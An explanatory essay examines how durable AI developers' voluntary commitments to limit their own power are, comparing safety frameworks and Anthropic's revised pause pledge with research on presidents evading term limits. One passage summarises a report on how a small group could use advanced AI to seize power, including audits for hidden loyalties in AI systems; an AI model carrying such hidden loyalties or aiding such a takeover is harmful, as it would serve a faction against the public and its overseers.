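# How durable are voluntary commitments by AI developers to limit their own power?

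## What does it mean for an AI developer to limit its own power?

Several companies that build the most advanced AI systems have publicly promised to restrain themselves, mostly without being legally required to. Some have said they will stop training more powerful models if their safeguards fall behind. Others have ruled out certain uses of their technology, agreed to let outsiders inspect their work, or given a board or trust a say over decisions that a chief executive would normally make alone.

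A developer that promises to limit its own power is making a self-binding commitment, which restricts what it will be free to do later, when it may want to do otherwise. A company that promises only what it will want to do anyway does not bind itself. A commitment is durable if it still constrains the developer once keeping it is against the developer's interests.

### Why anyone would tie their own hands

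The standard illustration of self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him steer for the rocks. He wants to hear it and live, so he stops his rowers' ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. Jon Elster, a political theorist at Columbia University, built an account of self-binding on this story in 1979. He returned to it in *Ulysses Unbound*, where he separates people's reasons for binding themselves, such as the passion Ulysses foresees, from the devices they use, such as his rope (Elster 2000, *Preface and Acknowledgments*).

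Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that looks best today no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott formalised the idea in 1977, in Nobel-winning work on economic policy. According to *Time Consistency*, Money and Banking's primer on that work, a policy is time inconsistent when whoever is in charge later will be able to go back on it and will have a reason to.

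An example shows how the reversal happens. Suppose a lab decides in year 1 whether to pause in year 3. The pause would cost it 10 units of revenue in year 3 and spare it 15 units of damage in year 4, say from an accident that better safeguards would have prevented. The lab counts anything in the present at full value and anything in the future at half.

| | Cost of pausing | Damage avoided | Net value of pausing |
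|---|---|---|---|
| Judged in year 1 | 5 | 7.5 | +2.5 |
| Judged in year 3 | 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 |

In year 1 the lab wants to pause in year 3, but in year 3 it wants to continue because the downside of pausing is now immediate, even though it has learned nothing new. A penalty above 2.5 for continuing in year 3 would make it prefer to pause again. The lab should willingly accept that penalty in year 1, since it would then get the pause it wants and never incur the penalty. Giving someone else a veto over further training would also work. An announcement alone does neither, unless the lab would lose more than 2.5 from the reaction of its staff, customers or allies if it publicly broke its word (an audience cost).

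Besides impatience, the reversal can also arise because a promise benefits its maker before it has to be kept. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. By the time such a practice becomes burdensome, the recruits have already joined and the company has had years of their work. This is closer than impatience to the case Kydland and Prescott studied, in which people act on what they expect a government to do later, and the government is then tempted to do something else.

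Sometimes the later self is right. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares Elster's title, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. A lab in year 3 usually does have news, such as that the model looks safer than people feared or that a rival has pulled ahead. The example suggests testing whether the lab in year 1 would have changed its mind on hearing the same news. If the expected damage falls from 15 to 8, the pause is a mistake even by the year-1 reckoning, because it costs 5 and saves 4. If the damage falls only to 12, the lab in year 1 would still have paused, though the lab in year 3 may well cite the new figure as its reason for going on. The test is hard to apply from outside, because the lab that wants to be released from its commitment is usually also the one reporting the news.

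### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

AI developers make most of their promises about dangerous capabilities in safety frameworks, published policies that state which capabilities the developer considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that their shared elements include an intention to set up internal and external oversight and to update the policy periodically. Developers have therefore, from the start, reserved the right to amend their policies. Anthropic has used that right often, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version since September 2023.

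The core of a framework is usually an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development until it does. In his example, X is the ability to give a malicious person without deep expertise advice that creates a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of that person producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should neither deploy nor store the model. Because no test can settle exactly when a model acquires X, Karnofsky suggests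 requiring the safeguards once tests show that the model is close to acquiring it.

Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about the future can sign the same text. Those who expect X soon get safeguards soon, and those who think X will never come expect to do little beyond testing. This helps politically, but it also means that some of the support for these promises came from people who did not expect them to constrain developers.

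The early versions differed in how much they demanded. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed further development of a model only if OpenAI rated its risk after safeguards "high" or below, on a scale that ran up to "critical". Google DeepMind wrote that it would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", so it did not have to pause. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies pledged that in the extreme they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Karnofsky himself did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also accepted escape clauses that let a developer drop its commitments if a rival that ignores them is close to building something more capable.

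### Four kinds of promise

Developers' promises restrict different things, and it helps to sort them by what the developer gives up.

- Limits on capability restrict what a developer will build. Under the first version of its policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. This is a pause commitment.
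- Limits on use restrict what a developer will let its technology do. Google's AI Principles of 2018 ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
- Limits on control take decisions or money away from the people who run or own the company. OpenAI in 2019 capped the returns of its first outside investors at 100 times what they had put in.
- Limits on secrecy let others see. Anthropic committed in autumn 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, outside examiners whose access resembles an employee's.

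Few of these commitments limit power in the strict sense, which requires that the company's leaders can no longer take the forbidden step on their own. If they still can, the commitment only regulates their conduct. The distinction matters most to people who worry about the leaders themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, recommends rules against such use, audits for hidden loyalties in AI systems, and security that holds even against senior executives. The report acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. It names technically enforced terms of service and government oversight as protections that no leader can remove alone.

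By that standard, limits on use regulate conduct, since the executives who adopt a list of forbidden applications can also shorten it. A pause reduces a developer's power once it happens, because the developer goes without a stronger model, but until then its leadership can still decide not to pause. Audits and disclosure don't remove any of the developer's options. They give outsiders knowledge, which is useful only if the outsiders can act on it. Under its current policy, Anthropic lets external reviewers publish their criticisms, but the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on deployment.

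Limits on control come closest to the strict sense. Anthropic's policy requires explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, when the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway. But the board can also approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry include far stricter controls, which would stop even the chief executive from bypassing the rules on how staff may use the most capable models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

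The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six US companies signed on 29 September 2026, also mostly concerns conduct. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reduces its terms to three instructions, the last of which is "police yourselves".

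In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with one that depends on what rivals do, which started a dispute over whether a promise binds a developer that can rewrite it. The original wording had been softer than many remembered. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A critic replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. The critics' central complaint was that developers haven't committed to pausing under a condition if they can change the condition whenever they like. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally.

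A promise that a developer can rewrite can still constrain it, to the extent that rewriting brings delay or embarrassment or needs approval from people who may refuse. The critics are right, though, that this one did not make it impossible for the developer to change course. Deliberately making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules is called entrenchment. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster quotes Spinoza on the extreme case of the Persian kings, who were worshipped as gods by their subjects but could not repeal a law once it was established.

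### Why compare developers with presidents?

AI developers have only a few years' record of keeping or breaking such promises. Presidents have a much longer record with term limits, the rules in many constitutions that cap how long or how often one person may be president. Term limits are a useful comparison for three reasons. First, they are clear, because anyone can see whether a president left office when the term ended. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, think this clarity very likely makes them easier to enforce. A threshold for "dangerous capability" lacks that clarity. Second, the people under term limits are powerful and have a strong motive to escape them. Third, there are many cases. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveys every attempt to escape term limits since 2000.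 The study covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries, according to the University of Virginia School of Law, and about a third of those who reached the end of their term tried to stay.

One obvious weakness of the comparison is that most presidents did not choose their term limit but had it imposed on them by a constitution. Ginsburg and his co-authors describe term limits as precommitments by the polity, which gives up its freedom to keep a popular leader in office. Elster came to doubt that constitutions are self-binding. He credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others", and although he finds it too stark, he now thinks it is nearer the truth than his earlier view. He points out that Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

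An AI developer writes its own limits and any revisions to them. Presidents are therefore better evidence of what powerful actors do once a limit constrains them than of why they would choose one. Developers' promises are probably weaker than limits on presidents, since a president who wants to stay in office usually has to win over a legislature, a court or the voters, while a developer may need only its own board. Seip's remark also has some relevance to AI. Karnofsky says his case for if-then commitments always depended on policy, with voluntary promises preparing the way for regulation that would bind everyone else too.

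Both cases raise the question at the centre of *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, of what makes a limit hold without physical restraint. A popular president could often get away with ignoring a limit, yet many obey. The main possible explanations are enforcement by others, the consequences of breaking one's word in public, and the design of the institution.

### Honoured, amended, evaded

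A limit is honoured when the actor does what it required, amended when the actor or its allies change the text by the accepted procedure, and evaded when the actor ends up past the limit by any route. Amendment and evasion have to overlap, because Versteeg and her colleagues found no attempt to stay in office in which a president simply ignored the constitution. A president who has the limit lifted and then stays on has both amended and evaded it. If the change frees only later presidents and the incumbent leaves office, the limit has been amended, but the person it bound has still honoured it. Similarly, a lab that rewrites its pause rule for clarity and still pauses has honoured the rule, while a lab that rewrites the rule and keeps training has evaded it, even if the procedure was open.

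We can learn how durable a limit is only from cases where keeping it requires a sacrifice. A term limit may have had no effect if the president who leaves on time would have been voted out anyway. Likewise, a commitment to pause is untested while no model comes near the threshold. Even an actual delay can be hard to interpret. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which he called a substantial sacrifice in a field where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that he described the decision as proactive and not prompted by any incident. The company's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share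 price is a crude measure, and losing a lead may hurt the company more later, but a delay that investors reward is weak evidence that the company would still delay if it expected its shares to fall.

A developer can also change a commitment before it has to act on it, because it foresees the drawbacks of keeping it. Anthropic explains that it gave up its unconditional commitment because a developer that paused while others raced on might leave the world less safe, and it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Presidents who want to stay past their term limits also tend to change the rules while they are still in office. Checking only whether a promise was kept when the time came to act on it would miss both kinds of change.

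## How often do presidents escape their term limits, and how?

Since 2000, roughly one in five presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term have escaped the limit. About a third tried to stay, and Versteeg and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the attempts succeeded, so about 22 percent escaped and 11 percent tried and failed. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried. If their success rate was similar, about a third of presidents there escaped.

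### What counts as an attempt

Each of the 234 cases behind these figures is a year, from 2000 on, in which a president's last permitted term was due to end, so the same president can be counted more than once. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia appears twice because he had the constitution amended to get past a limit in 2006 and then reached the new limit in 2010. Versteeg and colleagues left out presidents whose terms had not yet expired by August 2018. This excludes Xi Jinping, whose second term ran until 2023, even though China had abolished its presidential term limit in March 2018.

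The researchers used news reports and earlier scholarship to write a memo for each country on whether the president tried to stay in office, how, and with what result. They always counted a formal step, such as an amendment bill or a court case, as an attempt. For less formal efforts, they asked whether the president had taken concrete steps and whether the proposal had caused unrest. They counted Frederick Chiluba of Zambia because he pushed for an amendment amid a campaign of intimidation and dropped it only the day before the bill was due in parliament. They did not count Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina because she never took up the idea of a third term, although talk of one brought huge protests in 2012.

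This procedure found sixty attempts, of which forty succeeded. Those counts match the headline fractions only loosely, since sixty is 26 percent of 234 and forty is 17 percent. Sixty would be a third of about 180, so the headline fractions may exclude presidents who died, resigned or lost office before reaching their term limits. Presidents escaped their limits in 17 to 22 percent of cases, depending on which base is used.

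The share of presidents who stayed in office is a little lower than the share of attempts that succeeded. Six of the sixty attempts were meant to benefit a past or future president, such as a 2003 ruling by Costa Rica's top court that allowed former presidents to run again. Abdoulaye Wade's attempt in Senegal counts as a success because the constitutional court let him run again in 2012, although he lost the election.

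### Five ways past a limit

The table sorts the sixty attempts by the main method each president used.

| Method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 | 63% |
| Adopting a new constitution that restarts the count | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Having a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Installing a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 | 33% |
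| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| All | 60 | 40 | 67% |

**Amendment** is the most common method, probably because it makes staying in office constitutional. Paul Kagame of Rwanda did it with hardly any opposition. In 2015, 3.6 million of the country's roughly six million voters signed petitions asking parliament to let him run again. Both chambers passed an amendment by the required three-quarters majority, and 98.9 percent of voters approved it in a referendum. Kagame didn't disclose his plans until after the vote, when he said he could only accept the public's request. The amendment allowed him alone one more seven-year term. He may then seek two five-year terms under the new general rule, which could keep him in office until 2034.

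Presidents do not seem to reduce their chances by asking for more. All sixteen attempts to abolish term limits succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen attempts to add a single term failed. Versteeg and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the presidents involved, since a president strong enough to abolish the limit has little reason to ask for less. The perfect record may also partly reflect how they classified cases, because it leaves out a failed attempt at abolition in Malawi. President Bakili Muluzi tried to abolish the country's limit in 2002 and fell three votes short in parliament. He then asked for one extra term and failed again.

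Presidents often change the rule years before it would remove them. Cameroon lifted its limit in 2008, three years before Paul Biya's last permitted term was due to end, and China lifted its limit five years ahead. Emomali Rahmon of Tajikistan changed the rule twice. Under the peace agreement that ended the country's civil war in 1997, presidents could serve only one seven-year term, partly to give the Islamist opposition a chance at the presidency. That rule would have removed Rahmon in 2006, but a referendum in 2003 allowed him two more terms. A second referendum abolished the limit in 2016, four years before those terms were due to end.

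**A new constitution** can restart the count of a president's terms, on the argument that terms served under the old one belong to a different legal order. Evo Morales won the Bolivian presidency in 2005. The 2009 constitution allowed two consecutive five-year terms, and in 2013 the constitutional court ruled that his years under the old constitution didn't count. This let him run in 2014 for what was legally his second term, though during the negotiations over the new constitution he had reportedly promised not to. The legal argument has never failed, but presidents can seldom plan on using it, because rewriting a constitution opens all of their powers to negotiation and a constituent assembly is harder to control than a legislature.

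**Court reinterpretation** requires a compliant court, but not a supermajority or popularity. A term limit barred Daniel Ortega, who had governed Nicaragua in the 1980s and returned to office in 2007, from running again in 2011. In 2009 the Supreme Court let him run, reasoning that the limit violated equality because it applied to presidents and not to legislators. The court also gave the original 1987 constitution, which had no limit, priority over the 1995 amendment that added one. Ortega won in 2011, and an amendment abolished the limit in 2014. Court reinterpretation worked in all four cases that involved a sitting president. It failed once, for a former president of Guyana, whose side won in the national appeal court but lost at the Caribbean Court of Justice, a regional court.

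**A controlled successor** lets a president formally obey the term limit while keeping power. In 2008, Russia's constitution barred Vladimir Putin from a third consecutive term. He endorsed Dmitry Medvedev, who had no electoral experience and won the presidency. Putin became prime minister and remained the more powerful of the two. A constitutional amendment then lengthened future presidential terms from four years to six, and Putin returned as president in 2012.

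The chosen successor may never take office, or may stop taking orders once there. Daniel arap Moi of Kenya chose the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta as his party's candidate in 2002 because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". Senior colleagues whom Moi had passed over left the party and joined the opposition, which won. The method has succeeded only in Russia and Azerbaijan, and Putin is the only clear example of it working as intended. In Azerbaijan, Heydar Aliyev's son Ilham took over in October 2003, but the father was already seriously ill and died less than two months later, so he can hardly have governed through his son.

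**Delaying elections** requires a believable emergency and usually gives a president a couple of extra years at most. The exception is José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola. His term was due to end in 2002, the year a long civil war finished, but the government kept postponing the vote until 2012, saying the country needed more time to prepare. By then a new constitution had also reset his term count. It allowed him two more terms, but he served only one and retired in 2017.

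### What presidents do when one method is not enough

The success rates cover each of the five methods separately, but a president who fails with one can often try another. Morales lost a referendum in early 2016 that would have let him run yet again. The following year Bolivia's constitutional court struck down the limit, partly on the ground that the limit violated his human rights. Versteeg and colleagues found nine attempts that combined methods, and all nine succeeded. This doesn't prove that combining methods helps, since presidents who combine them may also be more determined and have more allies.

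Putin has continued to combine them. *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a July 2026 report by Grothe and Vaughan for the US organisation Freedom House, describes how in 2020 he secured constitutional amendments that cap a president at two terms but ignore the terms that he and his predecessors had already served. The amendments may allow him to stay in office until 2036, even though they look like a tighter limit.

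Nayib Bukele of El Salvador took control of the institutions that might have stopped him before he changed the term limits. During a long state of emergency, according to HeraldNet's *It’s a free country — for 21 percent of the world*, he replaced the attorney general and every member of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber with loyalists. In July 2025 a legislature packed with his supporters amended the constitution to lengthen presidential terms from five years to six and abolish term limits, an amendment the chamber might have reviewed.

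Some presidents have also had to remove age limits to stay in office. Uganda removed its term limit in 2005, but the constitution still barred anyone over 75 from the presidency, and Yoweri Museveni would have been 77 at the 2021 election. Parliament removed the age limit in 2017. Djibouti removed its age limit in October 2025 for Ismail Omar Guelleh, who has been in office since 1999. Togo instead replaced its presidential system, and its former president now holds a new executive post without a term limit.

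### Lawful in form

In all sixty attempts the president claimed to be acting under the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues also list nine earlier cases, drawn from older records, in which a leader simply disregarded the constitution, from Costa Rica in 1870 to Eritrea in 1993. They link the change to a new kind of authoritarian leader, who wins elections and keeps a legislature and courts because they make his rule look legitimate. In 46 of the sixty attempts the leader had first come to power in a democratic election.

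However, the finding is about whether presidents appeared to follow the constitution, and some barely did. In 2009 Niger's constitutional court ruled that President Mamadou Tandja could not hold a referendum to extend his time in office. He replaced the court, assumed emergency powers without the parliamentary approval that the constitution required, and held the referendum anyway. A coup removed him six months later.

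In Burundi, the constitutional court accepted Pierre Nkurunziza's argument that his first term did not count because the legislature, rather than the voters, had chosen him. The court's vice-president fled the country shortly before the decision, citing death threats. Versteeg and colleagues class this as a successful use of the courts, while Grothe and Vaughan call the resulting third term unconstitutional. Both descriptions are defensible, because the court had the authority to interpret the constitution but apparently could not freely rule against him.

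Legal form still has some value. It forces a president to go through a legislature, a court or a referendum, where others can resist, and fifteen of the forty amendment attempts failed, mostly because of such resistance. But because presidents can escape term limits by legal means, open violation is a very poor test of whether a limit is durable. Forty presidential term limits have given way since 2000, none of them through open violation.

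### The longer record

Ginsburg and colleagues' 2011 article, which goes back to 1875, gives a more reassuring picture for democracies. Of 644 heads of state with limited terms, 45 percent left early, 44 percent served their full time and left, and 11 percent overstayed. Many of those who left early never had the chance to overstay, so the article also examines the 352 leaders who reached their limit. Of these, 89 tried to stay and 71 succeeded. Those 71 are about 20 percent of the 352, close to the 22 percent since 2000.

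Overstaying was much less common among leaders who took office in a democracy (15 of 160, or 9 percent) than among the rest (56 of 192, or 29 percent). The researchers deliberately set a low bar for democracy, to include new and marginal ones. They classified leaders by the system in place when they took office, so the 15 include people who went on to dismantle democracy, such as Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus. The rate is presumably lower still in well-established democracies, and Ginsburg and colleagues conclude that leaders there observe term limits "with remarkable frequency".

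How long a leader stayed depended on the method. Leaders who amended the constitution typically gained about four extra years, or roughly one more term. Those who replaced it gained about six, and those who suspended it gained about ten.

The lower success rate of attempts since 2000, 67 percent against 80 percent in the older record, probably doesn't mean that evasion has become harder. Ginsburg and colleagues found only 18 failed attempts in some 135 years, while the later study found 20 in less than two decades. The spread of term limits to more countries may explain some of this gap, and missing evidence probably explains some too. Records show when a president overstayed, but one who sounded out his party in 1890 and gave up may have left no trace. If the older failures are undercounted, the older success rate is too high and the share of leaders who tried is too low. The share who overstayed,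 about a fifth, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on finding the failures.

The two studies also define escape differently. Ginsburg and colleagues define an overstay as remaining beyond the maximum that applied when the leader first took office. Putin did not overstay in 2008 by that definition, because he left the presidency on time, though they mention him as having kept the rule but violated its spirit. Their data also cannot capture court rulings like Nicaragua's. For both reasons, their figures would miss some of the newer methods.

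### Presidents in office now

A third way to count is by current heads of state. Grothe and Vaughan found that in at least 36 countries, the head of state had changed the rules on term limits or benefited from such a change. More than 85 percent of the presidents seeking to stay longer in office govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, its lowest category for political rights and civil liberties, and the rest govern countries it rates Partly Free.

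The count of 36 doesn't give a success rate, because it doesn't include how many presidents reached a limit. It also leaves out failed attempts, such as that of Macky Sall of Senegal, who tried to delay the February 2024 election, failed, and left office. The number also depends heavily on how long successful evaders stay in office. If one president worldwide escapes a limit each year, a count on any given day will find five of them if each stays five more years, and twenty if each stays twenty, even though the rate of escape is the same. Biya and Museveni both escaped limits in the 2000s and are still in office, after 44 and 40 years, so the 2026 figure includes them.

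Freedom House rates a country as it is today, after the president has had years to weaken its courts and press, so some countries may be Not Free partly because their presidents stayed. The 85 percent figure therefore does not measure how likely a president in an unfree country is to evade a limit, and it probably overstates how unfree these countries were when their presidents did so. The older comparison of 9 and 29 percent is a better guide to that likelihood because it classifies countries before the leader had a chance to change them.

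Grothe and Vaughan also write that evasion is increasing, and name six countries where presidents moved to extend their tenure in 2025 alone. That would be nearly twice the earlier rate, since the sixty attempts between 2000 and August 2018 come to about three a year. But the two counts are too different to establish a trend, because the newer list is broader. It includes Djibouti's age limit and a rule change by the military government in Chad. It also includes Guinea-Bissau, where President Umaro Sissoco Embaló obtained a court ruling that postponed an election by a year but was deposed by the army in November 2025.

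Studies can classify the same event in opposite ways. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2023) lists Moi as the first Kenyan leader to respect the limit, because he left in 2002, whereas Versteeg and colleagues record a failed attempt to rule through Kenyatta. The Africa Center lists Wade's Senegal among the countries that kept their limit against a challenge, but Versteeg and colleagues count Wade's attempt to evade it as successful. The Africa Center classifies cases by whether the leader left, while Versteeg and colleagues classify them by what he tried and whether the legal obstacle was removed.

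The Africa Center for Strategic Studies counts countries instead of leaders, which again makes term limits look weaker. It concludes that 30 of Africa's 54 countries have no functioning limit on a leader's time in power, but a leader had evaded a limit in only 14 of those. Eight had suffered military coups that suspended or disrupted the constitution, and the other eight had no term limit to begin with.

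### The presidents who never appear in the figures

All the success rates cover only presidents who reached their term limit, and many never do. Of the 292 leaders recorded as leaving early since 1875, about half left by regular means, mainly elections, and nearly a third were forced out by coups or other irregular means. Some of them would surely have tried to stay if they had lasted longer. Leaders who reach the end of their last term are likely to be more popular than average, or better at holding on to power, so they probably escape term limits at a higher rate than presidents in general would.

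Other presidents want to stay past their limit but don't try because they expect to fail. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to overstay but did not try because he knew it would never succeed. Versteeg and colleagues do not count his case as an attempt. Leaving out such cases makes the limit look weaker than it is. Suppose 100 presidents reach their limit, 33 try to stay, and 22 succeed. The limit seems to have stopped 11 of 33, or a third. If another 20 wanted to stay but didn't dare try, it stopped 31 of 53, or nearly 60 percent. The figure of 20 is invented because nobody knows the real one.

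Selection can also make term limits look stronger than they are. Some of the presidents who left on time were tired, or believed that leaders ought to step down, and would have left without a limit. Versteeg and colleagues knew of no study that had separated the effect of the limit from these other motives.

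## Can a limit be written so that it is harder to escape?

Careful drafting makes a term limit harder to escape, but no wording has reliably stopped a president who controls both the legislature and the courts. African constitution-makers have tried clearer language, larger majorities, extra referendums and unamendable clauses since the 1990s, but Markus Böckenförde finds in *The No-Benefit-Rule's Struggle for Survival* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that these have not had the desired effect. Liberia and Zimbabwe tried a different rule, under which a president who loosens the limit does not benefit from the change. Zimbabwe's government overrode that rule in July 2026.

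### Making the limit harder to change

Plain wording gives judges less room to reinterpret a limit. Limits often don't say whether terms served before a rule change still count. In Senegal, judges restarted President Wade's count after an amendment, which let him run again in 2012. Drafters can prevent this by specifying which terms count. Even plain wording can be disputed, though. In 2026, Zimbabwe's justice minister argued that the length of a term is not a limit, although Elkins (2021), in *Term‑limit evasions and the non‑compliance cycle*, had found it difficult to imagine anyone misinterpreting the length or number of a president's terms.

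Supermajority requirements let a minority of legislators block a change, and one stopped Muluzi in Malawi by three votes. They are little use if the president can manufacture the majority. Zimbabwe requires two-thirds of each house to amend the constitution. *Executive Consolidation by Constitutional Disruption* (Hofisi, 2026) reports that the ruling party, ZANU-PF, reached two-thirds in the lower house only after the main opposition party had recalled a series of legislators from parliament.

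A constitutional limit can also be harder to remove if the two chambers of a legislature must vote on amendments separately. Suppose a lower house has 200 members, a senate has 50, and an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes. The president can count on 150 votes in the house and 20 in the senate. If the chambers vote separately, the amendment fails because it needs 34 senators. If they vote together, it passes with 170 of 250 votes, three more than it needs. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025), a study of countries that became democracies from the 1970s on, uses a new dataset of amendment rules to examine how joint and separate voting affect compliance with term limits.

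Requiring the chambers to vote separately helps only if the second chamber is willing to reject a change. In Zimbabwe, the requirement once delayed an amendment but didn't stop it. The Senate eventually passed the bill after a 2020 court case over the lack of a two-thirds vote in that chamber, according to the notes in Veritas' *Constitution of Zimbabwe*.

Requiring a referendum protects a limit only where the government can lose the vote. In Bolivia, voters rejected Morales's 2016 proposal to let him run for another term. In Rwanda, voters approved a 2015 change that let Kagame stay in office, a result Böckenförde attributes to reprisals.

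An unamendable clause forbids any change to a presidential term limit. About twenty Latin American and African constitutions have one. A government can still replace the whole constitution, as the Republic of Congo did in 2015. A court can also strike down the clause, as the Honduran Supreme Court did that same year with an unamendable one-term limit and provisions that punished attempts to alter it. Even so, Elkins reports that unamendable clauses deter evasion, though he calls them "no silver bullet". Böckenförde is more pessimistic, but his view is compatible with Elkins's finding because he cites limits that failed, not presidents who were deterred from evading them.

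### Taking away the motive

A no-benefit rule lets a legislature lengthen terms for future presidents, but a loosened limit does not apply to anyone who held the office before the change. A president who wants more time for himself therefore gains nothing from loosening the limit. The country also keeps most of its flexibility, because legislators can still change a limit they think is too short.

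In Africa, only Liberia and Zimbabwe have adopted one. Böckenförde notes that Liberia's has held for 40 years, but few presidents there have had a reason to break it. Civil wars took up much of the period, and only one president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, has reached the end of a second elected term.

Zimbabwe adopted its rule in the 2013 constitution, when Robert Mugabe had been in power for 33 years. Under section 328(7), an amendment that lets people stay longer in a public post does not apply to anyone who held that post, or an equivalent one, before the change. The drafters anticipated that a government might try to repeal this rule first. Most of the constitution can be changed by two-thirds of each house, but a change to section 328 also needs a majority in a national referendum. Section 328(8) prevents the government from removing the referendum requirement and section 328(7) together.

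Böckenförde compares this protection to a poison pill, a corporate defence that makes a hostile takeover slow and expensive without ruling it out. As he reads section 328, a president who wants to stay longer must first persuade two-thirds of each house and a majority of voters to repeal the no-benefit rule. Parliament can extend the president's term only after that, in a separate amendment.

### How Zimbabwe's government overrode the rule

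Emmerson Mnangagwa took power in a military coup in 2017 and won elections in 2018 and 2023, so the constitution required him to leave office in 2028. He had called himself a "constitutionalist" who would follow the constitution "to the letter", according to Human Rights Watch's *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President’s Term* (2026). In 2024 a ZANU-PF conference resolved to keep him in office until 2030, and on 16 February 2026 the speaker of parliament published a bill to allow this.

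The *Constitution of Zimbabwe (Amendment) Bill, 2026* lengthened presidential terms from five years to seven. A new subsection applied the longer term to the sitting president "notwithstanding section 328(7)", the no-benefit rule, which the bill left in place. Another clause did the same for sitting members of parliament, so the people whose votes the government needed would also gain two years. The bill provided for no referendum, and it transferred the election of the president from the voters to parliament.

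The government probably avoided a referendum because it might have lost, which suggests that the referendum requirement was a real obstacle. ZANU-PF's share of the presidential vote had fallen from 61 percent in 2013 to barely over half, according to Hofisi. Of 540,037 written submissions on the bill, 99.5 percent supported it, according to a committee report in the Senate record of 23 June, published by the Parliament of Zimbabwe (2026). But Human Rights Watch documented attacks on opponents and arbitrary arrests, and found that violence at the public hearings had tainted the process.

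Ziyambi Ziyambi, the justice minister, told the Senate that no referendum was necessary because the bill did not change a term limit. He said it kept the two-term cap and only changed how long each term lasted. He compared the presidency to a field and each term to a growing season, arguing that a longer season does not give the farmer more seasons. He also insisted that the word "notwithstanding" overrode nothing and clarified that the no-benefit rule had never applied.

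He had a precedent from 2021, when Zimbabwe let its top judges stay on from age 70 to 75 and applied the change to sitting judges with the same "notwithstanding" wording. The High Court ruled that the no-benefit rule prevented this. In *Marx Mupungu v Minister of Justice, Legal and Parliamentary Affairs*, Makarau and Patel (2021) explain why the Constitutional Court's judges refused to step aside from the case, although the High Court's order covered them too. The judges then upheld the extension, reasoning that a later retirement age "does not constitute the extension of any term limit" (judgment quoted by Bulawayo24).

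That precedent supports the minister less than he suggested. A retirement age depends on when a judge was born, whereas two terms of five years cap a president's tenure at about ten years. Section 328 defines a term-limit provision as one that limits how long a person may hold a public office, and this definition seems to cover the length of a term. On the minister's reading, parliament could lengthen each term to 30 years without changing the term limit. The minister acknowledged that the 2021 judgment listed the provision on presidential term length as an example of a term limit, but he dismissed this as a non-binding aside. Hofisi adds that if the no-benefit rule did not apply, the bill would not have needed to override it by name.

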